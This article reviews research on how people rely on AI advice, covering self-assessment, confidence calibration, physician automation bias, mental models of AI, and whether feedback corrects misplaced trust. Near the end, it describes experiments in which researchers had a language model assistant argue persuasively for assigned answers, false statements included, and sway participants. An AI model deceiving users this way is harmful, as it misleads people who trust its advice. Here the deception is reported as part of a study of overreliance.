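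In the experiment, the accuracy gap between the two groups in the tutorial narrowed in the same way, from 27 percentage points to 4, and both groups ended fairly close to the average of 56.9% for all participants across the two batches. A harder second batch probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers randomised which batch came first.

To measure the tutorial's effect, one would need to apply the same grouping to the 125 people who did not take it and see how much their scores changed. He and colleagues do not report this comparison. Without it, the before-and-after figures are weak evidence that the tutorial improved anyone's self-knowledge, helped overestimators or harmed underestimators.

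The underestimators' RSR fell from 0.72 to 0.30, well below the overestimators' 0.52. Regression to the mean doesn't explain this result as well, because it should bring the two groups closer together without reversing their order. The tutorial may therefore have made underestimators worse at sticking to their correct answers. But each person's RSR depends on at most two questions, so the result could also be noise.

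He and colleagues also found that the overestimators whose self-assessment fell most were those whose accuracy rose most. They interpret the correlation of −0.770 as showing that better self-assessment accounted for 59.3% of the improvement in accuracy. But self-assessment is the estimated score minus the actual score, so it falls whenever the actual score rises and the estimate stays the same. Even if changes in people's estimates were unrelated to changes in their scores, and varied by the same amount, the correlation would be about −0.71, which by the same reasoning would account for 50% of the improvement.

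The difference in switching persisted more after the tutorial than the difference in accuracy. Overestimators switched 16 percentage points less than underestimators before the tutorial and 12 points less after it. With 87 people, a 12-point gap could be due to chance. If it is real, it suggests that some people are generally reluctant to switch, and that more of them were in the overestimating group. We can't tell whether they were reluctant because they overrated themselves, or whether their reluctance lowered their scores and so put them in that group.

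### Is the Dunning-Kruger effect an artefact?

Critics of the Dunning-Kruger effect make a similar argument about scores and luck. Kruger and Dunning's original study divided people into quarters by test score, and He and colleagues did the same with their first batch of participants. In the lowest quarter, 46 of 63 people (73.0%) overestimated their score, compared with 7 of 63 (11.1%) in the top quarter. The lowest quarter also had much lower RAIR (0.21 against 0.64) and RSR (0.18 against 0.76), although they spent slightly longer on the study. He and colleagues took this as evidence that the Dunning-Kruger effect leads to under-reliance.

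But in the example of the 80 people, everyone who scores 2 or 3 overestimates and nobody who scores 5 does, even though they all have the same ability and insight into it. Replication Index, a blog about research methods in psychology, summarises the critics' point that low scorers are bound to overestimate their performance as long as people know their own performance imperfectly. PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* describes a demonstration in which researchers gave 1,154 fictional people random test scores and random self-rankings, and still obtained the familiar pattern. A further problem with the AI experiment is that He and colleagues formed the quarters by accuracy after advice, so people who used the advice badly were more likely to end up in the lowest quarter.

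Kruger and Dunning made the stronger claim that people who lack a skill also lack the ability to notice their mistakes. To test this, researchers need to check whether low scorers judge themselves less accurately than regression to the mean would predict. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, found that the size of people's errors about their own intelligence did not depend on their measured intelligence. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, replied that this result probably came from how they converted people's self-ratings into IQ points. They used a linear scale, but one that followed the bell curve of IQ scores would probably have been more appropriate.

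Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, built a mathematical model of how people judge their own ability. A person in the model starts with a belief about her ability and updates it according to which questions she thinks she got right. With probability ε, she is wrong about whether an answer was correct. At an ε of 0 she always knows, and at 0.5 her judgment is no better than chance.

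In one version of the model, ε is the same for everyone. Low scorers still overestimate, because a person who is unsure how she did will sensibly stay close to what she expected. Someone who expected to get half the questions right and got very few will therefore guess too high. In the other version, people with lower scores are also worse at judging their answers:

ε = ε₀ − α × share of questions answered correctly

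Jansen and colleagues then repeated two of Kruger and Dunning's studies with far more people, 3,515 for grammar and 3,543 for logical reasoning. Each test had 20 questions. On the logic test, people got an average of 9.45 right and estimated 10.86. The model fitted significantly better on both tests when ε depended on the score. For logic, the best fit had ε₀ at 0.5 and α at 0.15. With those values, someone who got everything wrong would judge her own answers no better than chance, and someone who got everything right would still misjudge 35% of them.

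Low scorers seem to have less insight into their mistakes, and the Dunning-Kruger effect is not entirely an artefact. But assuming this difference in insight improved the fit only slightly, reducing the squared error by about 1.6% for logic and 1% for grammar. Most of the pattern appears even if everyone has equally poor insight.

When ε was the same for everyone, the value that fit the logic test best was 0.45. By this estimate, most people could barely tell which of their answers were right. If the same was true of the logic questions that He and colleagues used, participants would have had little basis for choosing which answers to keep when the AI disagreed, even if they knew their overall score exactly.

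### Later and related evidence

Gaole He and colleagues compare their result with a 2019 study by James Schaffer and colleagues, in which people played a game called the Diner's Dilemma with help from an intelligent assistant. Players who said they were very familiar with the task domain trusted the assistant more but relied on it less. Because these familiarity ratings were not calculated from final scores, rejecting good advice did not automatically raise them. The study is therefore better evidence than the 2023 experiment that confidence in oneself reduces reliance. But players who reported high familiarity did not necessarily overestimate themselves, since some may have been skilled enough to do without the assistant.

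A later experiment from the same research group suggests that beliefs about the AI may have been an important missing factor. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a doctoral thesis, reports a study by He, Abri Bharos and Ujwal Gadiraju in which 234 people tried to identify fake reviews. The AI answered eight questions correctly in each batch of ten. This time, the researchers asked participants to estimate how many questions the AI had got right and how many they had got right themselves after receiving its advice.

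Averaged over two batches, participants believed they had answered about 6.5 out of 10 questions correctly and the AI 5.8. They actually averaged 6.4, so they overestimated themselves by only about 0.1 questions, but they underestimated the AI by 2.2. They wrongly believed they were more accurate than the AI and under-relied on it, switching to its answer in only 31% of disagreements.

The quarter of participants with the lowest accuracy rated the AI lowest. They thought it had got 4.69 questions right, compared with 6.85 among the top quarter. This may be because people who make many mistakes often disagree with a system that is usually right. If they trust their own answers, each disagreement looks like an error by the AI. Overconfidence on single questions can then lower a person's opinion of the system, even if they estimate their own total accurately.

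In the 2023 experiment, He and colleagues measured participants' trust in the AI but did not ask how accurate they thought it was, so we don't know whether the overestimators thought they were better than the AI. In the thesis, He concludes that misjudging one's own competence can cause under-reliance and that misjudging the AI's competence can cause overreliance. The fake-review study suggests that underestimating the AI can also cause under-reliance.

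*To rely or not to rely* (2025) used similar questions with advice from a language model. In the experiment, 400 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and estimated quantities in images. They answered first alone and then with the model's advice and one of three interventions meant to improve reliance. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some settings, participants became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice, so a self-assessment made after seeing advice may partly depend on how the person used it. The experiment did not test whether people who overestimate their performance reject good advice.

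## Self-doubt, expertise and the acceptance of wrong advice

Users can also underrate themselves and doubt a correct answer. Suppose a user reads a man's profile and correctly guesses that he earns more than $50,000 a year, but feels only 55% sure. An AI system then predicts that he earns less. If she adopts its answer, she accepts an error she would have avoided by working alone.

A person can make this mistake even if she judges her overall accuracy correctly. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines people's confidence in single answers, whereas the tutorial in the 2023 experiment tried to correct their estimates of a total score.

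### Confidence and correctness, answer by answer

Ma and colleagues sort each first answer by whether it was right and whether the person's confidence in it was high or low. They call a wrong answer with high confidence overconfident and a right answer with low confidence underconfident. In the other two cases, confidence matches correctness. When a question has two options and the AI disagrees with the person, exactly one of them is right, so the person's correctness and confidence give four possible situations.

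| First answer | Confidence | AI's advice | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Low (underconfident) | Wrong | Gives up the right answer: overreliance |
| Right | High | Wrong | Keeps the right answer |
| Wrong | High (overconfident) | Right | Keeps the wrong answer: under-reliance |
| Wrong | Low | Right | Accepts the correction |

Ma and colleagues sort the AI's advice in the same way, using the confidence score that many systems can display. People are more easily tempted to accept wrong advice when the score is high and to dismiss right advice when it is low. Overreliance should therefore be most likely when a person who is right but unsure sees wrong advice with a high confidence score.

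The labels can mislead, because even perfectly calibrated confidence produces many "mismatches". In the first study, Ma and colleagues chose 20 cases on which the AI was well calibrated. Its confidence averaged 60% on ten of them, where it got six right, and 90% on the other ten, where it got nine right. By their definition, the AI's confidence did not match its correctness in seven cases, the six right answers with low confidence and the one wrong answer with high confidence.

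Someone who gives up a right answer has not necessarily doubted herself too much. If she is 60% sure and the AI is 90% sure of the opposite, and the two judgements are independent and well calibrated, her answer has only about a 14% chance of being right (0.6 × 0.1 against 0.4 × 0.9). She should switch, even though she will give up a right answer in about one such case in seven.

### Misplaced confidence and reliance errors

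In the first study, 94 people predicted whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age, education and occupation. They stated their confidence from 50% to 100%, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final decision. About half of them also saw the AI's confidence.

Ma and colleagues used the expected calibration error (ECE) to measure how poorly each participant's confidence matched her accuracy. The ECE is calculated by grouping a person's answers by stated confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose someone is 60% sure of ten answers and gets eight right, then is 90% sure of ten more and gets seven right. Both gaps are 20 points, so her ECE is 0.2. Comparing only her average confidence with her overall accuracy would hide these errors, because both are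 75%.

People with a higher expected calibration error (ECE), meaning a larger gap between their confidence and their accuracy, made more errors of both under-reliance (correlation 0.404) and overreliance (0.343). Participants also ended up with more wrong answers when their confidence did not match their correctness, as one would expect if people keep the answers they feel sure of and give up the others.

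The correlations are weaker evidence that self-doubt causes overreliance. Expected calibration error (ECE) rises with both overconfidence and underconfidence, so it does not show which one accompanied the acceptance of wrong advice. Skill may also explain part of the link. Ma and colleagues used the traditional measure of overreliance, which includes cases where the person was wrong from the start. If two people ignore the AI and always say they are 80% sure, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, the less accurate person has a higher ECE and will usually score worse on both overreliance and under-reliance.

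### Three ways to correct confidence

For the second study, Ma and colleagues removed the AI and compared three ways of improving people's confidence judgements. The 241 participants made ten predictions for practice and then 20 more under one of four conditions:

- **Think the opposite** (57 people): before stating their confidence, participants named features of the profile that favoured the other answer and gave the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
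- **Think in bets** (67 people): participants could bet up to ten coins on each prediction.
- **Feedback on calibration** (55 people): participants first made 20 extra predictions. After each one they saw the correct answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and at the end they saw how accurate they had been at each level of confidence.
- **Control** (62 people): participants received no help.

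All three methods made people more accurate than the control group, possibly because they thought harder. Only two of the methods, thinking the opposite and feedback, significantly lowered expected calibration error (ECE). Thinking the opposite was also more mentally demanding. The control group was the worst calibrated, but people in it rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the thinking-the-opposite and feedback groups did.

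Ma and colleagues suggest that the bets failed because the coins were not motivating enough, since ten were worth only five cents. The rules of the bet may have been a bigger problem. A correct prediction won the amount staked and an incorrect one lost it, so anyone more than 50% sure would gain the most on average by betting all ten coins. Someone who was 55% sure had the same best bet as someone who was 95% sure, so neither had a reason to work out how sure they were.

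### Why overreliance did not fall

Ma and colleagues chose feedback for the third study, in which 117 people predicted incomes with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw the AI's confidence, and 57 participants had first gone through the feedback session. This group's confidence was better calibrated than the other 60 participants', and when they disagreed with the AI, they more often followed whichever of the two was more confident. Their under-reliance was significantly lower, but their overreliance was not.

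Even the fall in under-reliance probably did not come from better decisions about when to use the advice. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched to the AI's answer, or in how often they ended up right after a disagreement. But the feedback group was 78% accurate before seeing any advice, significantly above the others, perhaps because its members had practised on 20 cases with the correct answers. Someone who starts with fewer wrong answers has fewer chances to reject a useful correction, so her under-reliance score falls even if she treats advice as before.

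Ma and colleagues offer several reasons why overreliance did not fall. The feedback reduced ECE, but it did not significantly reduce the share of underconfident or overconfident answers. Self-confidence is also only one of many influences on reliance. Finally, following the more confident party leads to errors when the AI's confidence is misleading, and in those cases the feedback group made significantly more errors than the other groups.

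This last explanation fits the results poorly if the mix of cases was the same as in the first study. In that study, only one of the seven cases with misleading confidence involved wrong advice. In the other six, the AI gave correct advice with low confidence, so following the more confident party would mostly have increased under-reliance.

A simpler reason is that the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the 20 cases, so each person's overreliance score depends on five questions and her under-reliance score on 15. This makes a real change in overreliance harder to detect. Practice may also have helped on the questions the AI already got right. By studying the correct answers, people could learn that educated, married managers usually earn more than $50,000, but a statistical model trained on thousands of profiles has already captured such patterns. It errs on the exceptions, and people who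 have learned the same patterns will tend to err on them too.

### Confidence and critical thinking at work

Experts might resist wrong advice better than other people because they start with more right answers and feel surer of them. A survey of people who use AI at work gives some support to the idea that self-confidence goes with closer scrutiny. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of tasks they had done with tools such as ChatGPT. The workers said they had thought critically, for instance by checking the output against other sources, in 59% of the 936 examples they gave.

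The workers also rated their confidence on five-point scales. Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task was associated with about half the odds of having thought critically (logistic regression coefficient −0.69). The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task (0.26) and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the output (0.31). General trust in AI made no significant difference once the model included these ratings.

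In their comments, a few workers said they doubted that they could check grammar or write a legal letter themselves, so they accepted the AI's text by default. Others wanted to check the AI's answers but could not, and 58 of the 319 described obstacles to doing so, such as not knowing enough about the subject. Biswas and colleagues suggest that software can create self-doubt by presenting a model as an expert, though they did not test this.

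Self-reports like these can show how people explain their habits and which attitudes go together, but not whether one causes the other. Workers who think a system is good may examine its output less, but workers who find faults in its output will also think less of the system. Lee and colleagues add that participants sometimes confused making less effort with thinking less critically. The survey also does not measure overreliance, because nobody checked whether the AI's output was right. A worker who didn't check a flawless email counts the same as one who missed an invented legal citation.

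### Physicians given wrong advice

Experiments with physicians have measured what happens when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received its real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

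| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT. The table probably understates the effect of a flawed recommendation, because it averages over all six cases and only three had errors. If the errors did no harm in the other cases, physicians were about 37 points less likely to choose the right diagnosis when the recommendation was flawed.

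But overreliance explains only part of that gap. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it compares wrong advice with right advice. Some physicians in the error-free group may have reached the right diagnosis only because ChatGPT supplied it. Physicians who received wrong advice on the same case would then have missed the diagnosis without abandoning a correct judgment of their own.

A two-stage experiment separates these possibilities. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians who work in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with an answer from a language model and the sources it cited. The model produced its errors itself. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 64.3% of their wrong answers when the model was right (RAIR). They also gave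 up 17 of the 48 right answers that the model contradicted with a wrong one, which gives an RSR of 64.6%. Twenty of the 46 had practised for at least ten years after their residency.

Before making a final decision, the physicians judged whether each source the model cited supported its answer. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the model's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. Chanda and colleagues warn that these numbers are small and that they did not vary the quality of the citations experimentally. Self-doubt could also produce this pattern, because the physicians rated the sources after seeing the model's answer. A physician who was already unsure of her own answer may have been more inclined to find support for the model's.

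Neither experiment shows how much experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study that does. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
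|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did about twice as well as the others but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. The figures don't show whether they resisted the wrong suggestions because they saw more in the images or because they were more confident in what they saw.

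General training on AI did not prevent the errors in the Pakistani trial, but information about the particular case may help. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it does not show which helped. The ratings may have worked as a second opinion, by giving physicians new evidence about which recommendations were wrong.

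### Skill at the task and skill at using AI

Being good at a task and being good at using AI for it may be different skills. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied both skills in a trivia tournament. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from 16 systems. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw its two AI teammates' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AI answers and 81.7% afterwards. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have scored 77.6%, so this was a clear case of complementary performance.

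The teams over-relied on AI less often than they under-relied on it. They swapped a right answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, and missed 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with a right one from an AI. The dermatology physicians gave up 35% of their right answers when the model contradicted them. That figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7%, which includes questions on which the AI teammates agreed with the team and so could not have misled it.

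The low rate also leaves out most of the wrong answers that teams accepted. In about half of all cases, a team had no first answer or was not confident in the one it had. Teams then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. By these figures, unsure teams accepted a wrong AI answer in roughly 13% of all decisions. Most of these decisions do not count as overreliance in the study, because the team had no right answer to give up. Accepting the AI's answer was also usually sensible, since the team had nothing better.

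A team's skill at trivia did not predict how well it used the AI's answers. Teams of middling skill had the best balance between under-relying and over-relying on the AI. Gor and colleagues name one strong team that under-relied on it and one weak team that over-relied on it. This would fit if strong players are sure of themselves and weak players are not, so skill may affect which mistake people make more than it affects how well they judge when to use the AI's answers. But with only nine teams, one or two unusual ones could produce the pattern.

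The tournament also tested whether teams knew when to let an AI act alone. In another part of the game, AI teammates could answer without anyone seeing the answer first, and a wrong answer could lose the team points, so teams could mute them. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The ninth, a strong team, muted its AI teammates too readily and missed out on the points they would have won.

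Knowledge of the subject did help when teams used it. An observer coded the reasons teams gave for revising an answer, and revisions based on their own knowledge were right 92.4% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those based on the AI's confidence scores. But agreement from an AI could make teams trust their own wrong answer. When one AI teammate gave the same wrong answer as the team, under-reliance rose from 3.9% to 64.5%, and Gor and colleagues report that highly skilled teams were particularly prone to this. When both AI teammates agreed on a wrong answer that the team had not given, overreliance rose above 10%.

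## What people believe a system can do and whether experience corrects it

People who have never used an AI system still have some idea of how often it will be right, and this affects whether they rely on it at first. The idea may come from a published accuracy figure, a slogan about how chatbots work or a ridiculous answer a friend posted online. Experience could correct it, but only if people find out which of the system's answers were wrong and draw the right conclusions from what they see.

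### Beliefs before use

Telling people that a system is accurate makes them rely on it more. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments that found this, including one from 2019 by Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach. Relying on it more is sensible if the stated accuracy applies to the user's own questions, but a chatbot's score on a law exam may be a poor guide to how well it drafts a will.

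Knowing only that advice comes from a computer has less consistent effects. In some experiments people trusted computers too little, and in others too much, which researchers call algorithm appreciation. One experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that the label can matter very little. Participants discussed questions with an adviser without being told whether it was a person or a language model. Among those who had talked to a person, 53% thought it was an AI. They followed the adviser about equally often (51% and 47%) whichever they believed, although they gave their guess only after the last conversation.

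Many people also have a theory of how language models work. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that people arrive at the common theories by taking something true too far.

| Misconception | What is true in it | Mistake it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | Their basic training is to predict the next piece of text | Dismissing what a complete product can do with tools |
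| Models give the average of the internet | They learn a probability distribution over possible texts | Assuming that bland output is inevitable |
| Models only memorise their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Treating every answer as copied text |
| Models remember everything about a user, or nothing | The model itself is fixed, but a product may store information separately | Thinking that a model learns from every chat, or that it keeps nothing |
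| Safety training is a removable filter | Developers can add separate filters to a product | Assuming that removing the training would leave the model otherwise unchanged |
| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | They can do many tasks without a human-like mind | Treating them as people, or dismissing their abilities |

The first misconception would lead people to underrate a system, while believing it has a human-like mind could lead them to overrate it. Lin also cites research showing that users confuse generating text with searching for it. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up every court case it mentions will not expect it to invent one. The article is a conceptual argument and does not measure how much each belief affects reliance.

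*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports an experiment on what participants believed about themselves, other people and AI agents. Participants tended to overestimate the AI agents' performance relative to their own. They also expected an AI agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. In the fake-review study by Gaole He and colleagues, by contrast, participants underestimated the AI by more than two questions in ten. People do not always overrate AI, but they may often expect its performance to be more uniform than it is.

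### What people conclude from a single answer

People can't test a chatbot on every question they might ask it, so they see some of its answers and guess how it would do on other questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such guesses. Each participant read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard language model benchmarks, covering subjects from law to arithmetic. The researchers did not name any model, so participants' opinions of particular companies did not affect the results.

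For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether the system would answer the other correctly. For example, a correct answer about a television comedy gave them no reason to expect correct arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs in later rounds of the survey. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, the final version scored the first higher 81% of the time. People's generalisations therefore follow a pattern. For instance, people were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one.

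People can generalise wrongly from seeing a model succeed. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, solved a puzzle that involved tracking football players as they swapped positions. People who saw this became more confident that it could solve an almost identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to show how a better model can give worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic, but assumes that the second can do all three. If she has ten questions of each kind, she gets ten right answers and no errors from the first model, and 20 right answers and ten errors from the second. She is better off with the first model if an error harms her more than a right answer helps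 her.

To test whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs would match each model's performance. Suppose that b is a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer a question correctly, and that an error is α times as bad as a right answer is good. Then:

- score when the model is right = b
- score when the model is wrong = α × (1 − b)

They divided the total by that model's highest possible score. A person with these priorities should use the model only when b is at least α ÷ (1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

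| Confidence needed to use the model | Alpaca (7B), a small model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of eight models when errors carried a small penalty and worst when they carried a very large one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can become overconfident in the most capable models, and that these models can then do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

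The figures support a weaker conclusion. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong. The two scores in the bottom row imply that people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right on those questions, and Alpaca 61%. The difference is tiny and rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's estimates of what people would believe. Dividing by each model's highest possible score also removes most of the advantage a model gets from making fewer errors. If people are equally overconfident about two models, one that makes 20 errors in 100 scores about the same as one that makes 60, although it would mislead its users about a third as often. The study suggests that people are no better at guessing where a strong model will fail than where a weak one will, but it doesn't show that they would be safer with the weak one.

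### Human difficulty as a guide to AI difficulty

People may generalise badly about what AI can do because they judge it as they would a person. A student who solves a hard equation can almost certainly add two fractions. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people apply the same reasoning to AI, a tendency the paper calls human projection.

They describe the projection with a formula:

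perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

If λ is 0, the person judges the AI's difficulties correctly. If λ is 1, she assumes they are the same as a human's.

Projection also affects what someone learns from a mistake. Suppose that strong students fail an easy problem 2% of the time and weak students 20%, while strong students fail a hard problem 60% of the time and weak students 90%. A teacher who thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak should lower her estimate of the chance that he is strong from 50% to 9% if he fails the easy problem, but only to 40% if he fails the hard one. This reasoning works for students but not for a system that fails easy and hard problems equally often, because its failures on easy problems are no more informative than its failures on hard ones.

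Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to online participants and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people averaged 67%, but how hard people found a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it. The researchers then paid 911 other participants to predict ChatGPT's success and 222 to predict a randomly chosen person's. For each extra percentage point of people who had failed a problem, predicted success fell by 0.65 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. Participants therefore expected ChatGPT to do about 16 points worse on a problem that 60% of people fail than on one that 10% fail, but it did about equally well on both. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and gained more after it solved a hard problem than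 after it solved an easy one.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes a similar, long-standing fallacy among AI researchers, that what is easy for people is easy for machines and what is hard for people is hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that seeing and moving feel easy to humans only because evolution has refined them for so long.

In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, projection led some people to rely on AI for the wrong tasks. The 117 participants made 60 choices between giving a mathematics problem to a human and giving it to an AI, and after each one they learned whether their pick had succeeded. The problems were of two colours:

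| | Human's success rate | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blue problems (easy for humans) | 78% | 66% |
| Green problems (hard for humans) | 23% | 66% |

At the end, participants chose whether humans or the AI should do ten more problems of each colour. Giving the blue ones to humans and the green ones to the AI would produce an average of 14.4 right answers, compared with 13.2 if the AI did them all. But someone who sees the AI do far better on hard problems may conclude that it is more able in general, and so also better on easy ones.

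Half of the participants saw an AI that had a name, typed out its answers and appeared in the instructions as an active agent. In this group, 34% gave the AI all the problems and 55% chose the best division. The other half saw an AI described as a "black box". Of these, 15% gave it all the problems and 73% chose the best division. Most people in each group learned the best division, so feedback on each choice can overcome projection. The groups were small, but the difference suggests that a human-like presentation makes the best division harder to learn.

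Projection can also make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a parenting advice chatbot. All the answers were useless, but some were mistakes that a person might plausibly make. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might make an understandable mistake and explain where to install one, or a stranger mistake and recommend baby food. Of the parents who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot instead of a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. In the first group, 3.3% went on to use Dewey, compared with 1.3% in the second.

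Parents were wrong to reject Dewey if strange mistakes reveal no more about its overall quality than understandable ones. Most of its answers were very useful. Strange mistakes are also the least likely to cause overreliance, because a parent who asks about car seats will notice an answer about baby food. She is more likely to act on a wrong answer that sounds expert, and such a mistake lowers her opinion of the system less.

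### Uneven competence in current models

Many of the failures of ChatGPT 3.5, an old system, have disappeared, but AI systems can still fail at things that people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, the model must say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

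The best five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Part of the drop is expected, because a model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent tries would get all four right only 89% of the time. But the difference matters to users, who may see a model succeed once and assume it always will. Of all the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception.

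Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already caused errors, so these figures do not show how often models fail on easy tasks in general. At least one of five models had to fail each original question at least once in four tries. Each question also had to have "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd in a system with such advanced abilities. The researchers had begun by collecting failures that people had shared widely on social media. If Dreyfuss and Raux are right, such mistakes damage a system's reputation most. People may distrust a model with a contract after seeing it miscount coffee mugs, or trust it to count the mugs after seeing it solve an olympiad problem.

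### Four experiments with consistently good and bad assistants

Even if people draw the wrong conclusions from single answers, they might learn how reliable an assistant is by using it repeatedly. Jones and colleagues tested this by giving people assistants that were always right, right half the time or always wrong.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0% (entirely unsure) to 100%. They got only about half of the questions right.

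Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers had instructed the assistant, a language model, to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could and to make false statements if necessary. The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers measured how often the participant adopted its answer.

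The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer after that last conversation, and how confident they had been in their own.

| Experiment | Feedback after each question | Initial confidence | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
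| 3, conversations (106 people) | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversations (97 people) | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI advisers (140 people) | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisers (123 people) | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

When participants learned the correct answer after every question, they followed the good assistants much more than the bad ones. Without this feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. An assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of people who were unsure of their answer and 48% of people who were almost certain of a correct one.

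The third experiment gives the best evidence on feedback, because the researchers randomly assigned who received it. But with fewer than 100 people, it could have missed a small effect of the assistant's record in the group without feedback, such as an advantage of about ten percentage points for the good assistant. In the second experiment, almost everyone followed every assistant, so a good record could hardly have made people follow one more often.

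### How feedback can increase overreliance

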